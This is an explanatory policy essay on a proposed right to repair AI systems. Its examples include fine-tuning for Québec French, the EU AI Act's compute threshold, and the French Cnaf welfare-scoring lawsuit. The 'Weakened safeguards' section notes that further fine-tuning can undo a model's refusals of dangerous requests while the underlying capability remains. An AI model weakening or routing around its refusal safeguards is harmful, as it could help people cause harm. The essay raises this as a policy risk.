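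Testing can also reveal a loss in performance that somebody can then reduce. Replacing half of the Québec text with standard French raised CroissantLLM's comprehension score from 40.8 to 50.1 and kept the dialect gains, but made the model worse at judging whether film reviews were favourable.

No set of tests will catch every side effect of a change, even when the developer makes it. Gomulkiewicz (2022), a law professor at the University of Washington, notes in *Considering a Right to Repair Software* that fixing one bug in ordinary software often introduces another, whoever does the fixing. The risk of side effects is therefore a good reason to test every change to a shared system, but a weaker reason to let only the developer make changes.

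### Weakened safeguards

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when the person doing it doesn't intend to.

According to *Answering in the User's Variety*, a paper on dialect, later training changed how models replied but left the underlying ability in place. Developers usually teach refusals at the same stage, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and more training could undo the refusal. This evidence is indirect because the paper did not measure refusals.

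Confining the change to a private copy does not remove the danger, since the copy's owner can use it to harm other people. Voluntary testing does not stop people who refuse it, but the provider of a hosted model can make testing a requirement. The provider can also check a customer's training examples before retraining and run separate filters around the retrained model. Nobody can impose these checks on a model that people have already downloaded. The danger is therefore a strong argument against forcing companies to publish the parameters of their most capable models, but a much weaker one against letting customers fine-tune those models under supervision.

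### Copyright and trade secrets

John Deere defended its software locks partly by arguing that it still owned the software, and AI companies could make the same argument about their models. Gomulkiewicz explains that repairing a program may infringe its owner's exclusive right to make modified versions, and may also infringe patents. A law that forced companies to hand over their code could expose trade secrets. Software that runs in the cloud is difficult or impossible for customers to repair.

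Gomulkiewicz drafts an amendment to US copyright law that would address part of this problem. Anyone who owns, leases or licenses a copy of a program could modify that copy to repair it, as long as nobody else used the result. "Repair" would mean restoring the program to its original specifications, or to later ones that its author had approved. The clinic would benefit only if it had a copy of the model and the model's specifications included handling Québec French. The amendment would not cover retraining a model for a new purpose, which Chowdhury also wants to allow.

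A company can let customers retrain its AI model without revealing its trade secrets. Google Cloud lets customers upload examples, then trains a version of its Gemini model for them on its own computers. Customers can use the retrained model without seeing Gemini's parameters.

But customers can fine-tune a provider's model only as long as the provider chooses to offer the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-service fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can fine-tune. The only Anthropic model on the list is Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. A legal right would stop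 a provider from withdrawing the service whenever it liked.

Gomulkiewicz doubts that most users need the ability to fix bugs. He suggests that lawmakers consider rights to go back to an earlier version, to refuse an update and to receive repairs for a set period. These rights would help a clinic whose hosted model stopped understanding Québec French after the provider updated it, but not a clinic whose model had never understood it.

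### Who answers for an altered model

Suppose the clinic hires a programmer to retrain its model, and the new version ranks an urgent message too low. The developer can blame the programmer, who can blame the original model. LoRA makes it easier to find out who is right, because subtracting *BA* restores the original parameters. An investigator could run the message through both versions, and if only the retrained one got it wrong, the repair probably caused the error. This still wouldn't settle who should compensate the patient. Open-source programmers generally disclaim all liability for their contributions, and Gomulkiewicz describes this as a settled view among them. Those terms may be fair between programmers, but the patient never agreed to them.

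The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was made. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the modifier must document only the changes and the new training data. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is a rule of thumb.

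Almost no outsider's repair would come near that figure. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²². The longest training run in the 2025 Québec study took less than 10²⁰ operations, well under 1% of that third, by a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

The guidance is not binding, though the Commission has based its enforcement on it since August 2026. It keeps paperwork from deterring people who want to make small repairs. But the amount of computing used to modify a system is a poor measure of danger, since a little training can weaken a safeguard. The guidance also does not settle who pays when a repair injures somebody.

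### What open-weight models already allow

People who run their own systems already have most of the power Chowdhury asks for. They can download an open-weight model and retrain it without asking its developer, as long as they follow its licence. They don't need their own hardware. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a rented service for models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* announced a similar service for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The most capable models are still hosted, but the *DialectLLM* results suggest that a smaller model with the right training can beat them at a narrow task.

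The patient in Québec, by contrast, cannot change the system the clinic uses. If the clinic used an open-weight model, the patient could download the same one, retrain it and show that it now recognised trouble breathing, but the clinic would go on sorting messages with the old version until it chose to install the new one.

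## Who would hold the right and who would owe it

The word "right" can mean a *liberty* or a *claim*, a distinction the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out in 1913. A liberty means only that the law doesn't forbid you to do something, while a claim means that somebody else owes you something. The patient in Québec has a liberty to retrain a model but no claim that the clinic install it. Farmers gained a liberty when the Librarian of Congress let them break the locks on their tractors, and a claim when Colorado required manufacturers to provide the tools.

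A right like this has a holder, something the holder can demand, and someone with a duty to provide it. Chowdhury has said most about what the holder could demand, which is reporting, patching and retraining. TED's summary describes the holder as "anybody" and leaves open who would have to comply.

An employer who buys software to rank job applications is most like the farmer. The employer can bargain over the contract but loses little when the software ranks a good applicant last, because there are others to hire. The recruiter may notice odd rankings but answers to the employer. The applicant bears the loss but sees only their own result. An association of applicants could collect hundreds of results and pay somebody to analyse them, but it would have to show that it spoke for the people it claimed to represent.

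The developer can retrain the model, but applicants may not know who the developer is. They know the employer, who can stop using the ranking or have a person read the lowest-ranked applications. It would make sense for the employer to owe the applicant a repair, and for the developer to owe the employer the means to make it. European shoppers already rely on a similar chain when they return a faulty kettle to the shop and the shop pursues its supplier.

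### The French welfare score

A French lawsuit is a useful test of these answers because it concerns people who neither own nor use the system that affects them. The national family benefits agency, Cnaf, oversees local offices that pay 13.8 million households each month. Cnaf gives every household a risk score, which the offices use to decide whom to check for overpayments.

According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, the current version of the score estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Cnaf derived the formula from 12,000 households that staff had checked at random, 18% of which had an overpayment of that size. Because the sample was random, the formula does not simply reflect inspectors' existing suspicions.

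Each fact about a household has an *odds ratio*, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. A household that receives more than €1,400 a month in benefits has an odds ratio of 2.9 compared with one that receives less than €200. If the household receiving less than €200 has a 10% risk, its odds are 1 to 9. A household that receives more than €1,400 but is otherwise alike then has odds of 2.9 to 9, a risk of about 24%.

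That figure comes from a formula for the period since Cnaf began pre-filling income declarations with payroll data, which it has done nationwide since March 2025. A separate formula covers earlier months, and Cnaf will stop using it in March 2027. Inspectors receive a list of households with the highest scores at the top. In 2024, under the previous version, the list led to 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the agency's total but 46% of those in which an inspector visited in person.

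In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) named people with disabilities and single parents among those the system harms. Ten more organisations, including trade unions and a group for single mothers, have since joined. The coalition wants a ban, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

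In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), its lawyers allege that the current version involves *direct discrimination*, which means treating people worse because of a legally protected characteristic. French law protects family situation and economic vulnerability, and having a partner without a job multiplies a household's odds by 1.3. Cnaf replies that it needs such facts to calculate benefits, and that these households more often forget to report that the partner has found work. The lawyers answer that using such facts to choose whom to inspect puts people at a disadvantage, while using them to calculate benefits does not.

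They also allege *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others without good reason. The formula uses neither sex nor nationality, but an internal Cnaf study from October 2025 found that single mothers and couples with at least one foreign partner were over-represented among the top 5% of scores.

Cnaf disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination. Inspectors check fewer than 2% of households this way, so they won't check many of the people in the top 5%. The lawyers think it very unlikely that the pattern would disappear among the people inspectors do check. They are probably right, but figures on actual checks would settle the point, and Cnaf has promised to collect them.

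Cnaf's broader defence is that low-income households receive the benefits most prone to error, so any accurate score will flag them more often. It adds that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income, which rarely misreport their income. This is a serious objection to random selection, the simplest alternative, though a random check doesn't treat anyone as a suspect.

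France's ombudsman sided with the coalition in October 2025, and Cnaf published the code of its new formula in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but searches have found no ruling.

### What a claimant would gain

A right to report faults would add little here, because the groups have already reported them to the agency and a court. Some of the groups also sit on Cnaf's ethics committee, which is how they obtained the internal study.

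A right to patch would add more. The coalition could delete the variable for a partner without a job from the published code, but the other odds ratios would then be wrong, because Cnaf estimated them all together. Recalculating them requires the files of the 12,000 households, which contain private details of income and family life that Cnaf could hardly release. A workable right would therefore let outsiders propose a change and would require Cnaf to test it on its own data, publish the effect on each group and explain any refusal.

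Even then, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a fault. Cnaf thinks a score works if it finds overpayments, but the coalition objects to scoring people at all.

The same court has already imposed a similar duty on the operator of a government system. In May 2026 it considered ANEF, the website through which foreigners apply for French residence permits. The site did not always let people correct errors, even when the authorities had wrongly refused a renewal because they had failed to record the previous permit. According to the Conseil d’État's *Public services* (2026), the judges gave the authorities six months to let users report such errors and change their information. ANEF is an ordinary online service, not a scoring model, but the judges required the body that runs it to make the changes.

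### Correction, explanation and contestation

European law already gives people three other claims, which are easy to confuse with repair.

| Claim | What a welfare claimant would get | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The agency fixes a wrong fact in the file, such as an income | The formula |
| Explanation | The agency says how the score contributed to a check | The check and the formula |
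| Contestation | A person reviews the decision and may reverse it | The formula |
| Repair | The agency changes the formula for everyone | Past decisions, unless somebody reopens them |

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the difference matters. The government compared welfare payments with tax records and, from 2016, sent out debt notices without human review. In many cases it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so the person seems to have been earning while on benefits. Payslips could get that person's debt cancelled, but others in the same position would keep receiving false debts unless the government changed the averaging rule.

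The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains all three existing claims. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, it must let the person obtain human review and contest the result.

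Much therefore depends on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Cnaf says that inspectors choose whom to check and may depart from the list. La Quadrature du Net argues that the score is itself the decision, relying on a December 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA that way. The group's best evidence is the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check nearly every household in the top 1% of scores. The committee also warned of a real risk that the score would count as an automated decision even with a person involved. La Quadrature's argument is persuasive for households at the top of the list but less so for those further down, where inspectors have more choice.

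A household can also raise its risk score by correcting its data. Cnaf reported in April 2026 that about 96% of pre-filled income declarations go through without changes. The score rises by a factor of 2.9 if a household lowers the pre-filled figure by more than €150 a month on average in at least two quarterly declarations and the specialist unit has not checked the changes. Some of these households are no doubt hiding income, but a worker who corrects an employer's repeated pay errors gets the same increase. Explaining the score to that worker would not lower it. Cnaf could repair the formula by ignoring corrections until somebody has checked them, which is the sort of change a claimant might propose and the agency might accept.

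The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them. That category covers many uses in hiring, credit and public benefits, though a formula as simple as Cnaf's may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a national authority.

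An amendment to the EU AI Act has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it is unclear how useful it will be before those duties apply. Nothing in the Act lets an affected person demand a change to the system.

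American laws on the most advanced models offer individuals less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California also protects whistleblowers who work for developers and gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Neither law entitles a rejected job applicant to a correction, an explanation, an appeal or a repair.

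### Giving the right to communities

If one person's repair changes a system for everyone, it may be better to give the right to a group. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Right to AI* that individuals and communities should take part in developing and governing the AI systems that shape their lives. They borrow from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should help to shape their city. Their right would apply before a system is built, while Chowdhury's applies only once it has a fault. French claimants could then have argued about whether to score households at all, which a right to repair doesn't cover.

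Mushkani and colleagues also want communities to own and manage data collectively, because society produces it. That might give a claimants' association access to the data it needs to test a new formula. The privacy problem would remain, since a household may object to its neighbours' association reading its file as much as to a stranger reading it.

Their four-tier model draws on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein put consultation only about halfway up, because officials can listen and then do as they like. Cnaf's ethics committee is at roughly that level, since it gave the coalition's members a hearing and useful documents but no power to stop the scoring.

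In *The Right to Contestation*, Collins, Redström and Rozendaal (2024) make a proposal closer to Chowdhury's. They describe challenging an automated decision as the digital descendant of repairing a machine, but they don't require the person to own anything. They borrow the repair movement's way of working, in which people with similar broken products find one another, share what they know and press the manufacturer together. They also value the "fixer", who understands a product both as its user and as its designer. A welfare adviser who can read Cnaf's published code would be a good example.

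Chowdhury is not alone in applying the idea of repair to AI. At DWeb Camp, Schlosser and colleagues linked repair to "algorithmic reparation" and asked why ordinary people would want to repair AI products. They use the comparison to argue more for a say in decisions than for access to a model's parameters.

### Unpaid work

Chowdhury's proposal could hand the public work that companies and regulators ought to do. This objection comes from related debates about automated decisions, not from a reply to her. Collins and colleagues complain that explanations of AI and GDPR notices still leave users to work out the consequences of their actions. They also note that people's ability to repair things depends on their income and free time. Robodebt is an example, because the government left many recipients to find old payslips and disprove its sums. In France, poor households are more likely to get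 a high score and less able to spare the time to read code.

One reply is that organisations can do the work on people's behalf. Three French groups run Espace de droits, a free website that helps people appeal, request explanations and obtain their data from welfare agencies. Claimants then don't have to start alone, but charities pay to find faults in a system the state built.

A better approach would be to change what the holder can demand. A farmer wants the tools because waiting for a dealer costs money. A welfare claimant mostly wants the agency to fix the formula, and a right to *have it repaired* would make the agency do the work and pay for it. Chowdhury could object that the agency would keep control, as it does when somebody merely reports a fault. But an agency can ignore a report, whereas a court could enforce a duty to test a proposed change and respond by a deadline.

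Some would rather rely on liability, testing before release, or independent audits. All of them place the work on institutions, and each does something that repair cannot:

- **Liability** compensates people for harm and gives companies a reason to avoid it. But new EU product-liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, deal with injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not pay a mother for an unfair inspection.
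- **Testing before release** can stop a fault before it hurts anyone. Cnaf did examine its new formula for bias and judged the differences between groups justified. When the dispute is over that judgement, more tests by the same agency won't end it.
- **Audits** measure what a single claimant cannot see. The coalition's case on indirect discrimination rests largely on Cnaf's own statistical study.

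Regulators can also act without waiting for individuals to build a case. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées : sanction de près de 825 millions d’euros à l’encontre d’UBER* announces a fine of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions. A fine that large gives a company a strong reason to change its system, though the people affected may still have no say in the changes.

These measures compete with a right to repair for money and political attention, and a government could use the right as an excuse to cut its inspectors. But in practice, repair depends on these measures. For example, if Cnaf removed the variable for a partner without a job, somebody would still have to check whether inspections of single mothers had gone up. Cnaf's inspectors would have the same number of visits to make, and more of those visits could go to single mothers, whose scores would not fall because they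 have no partner.
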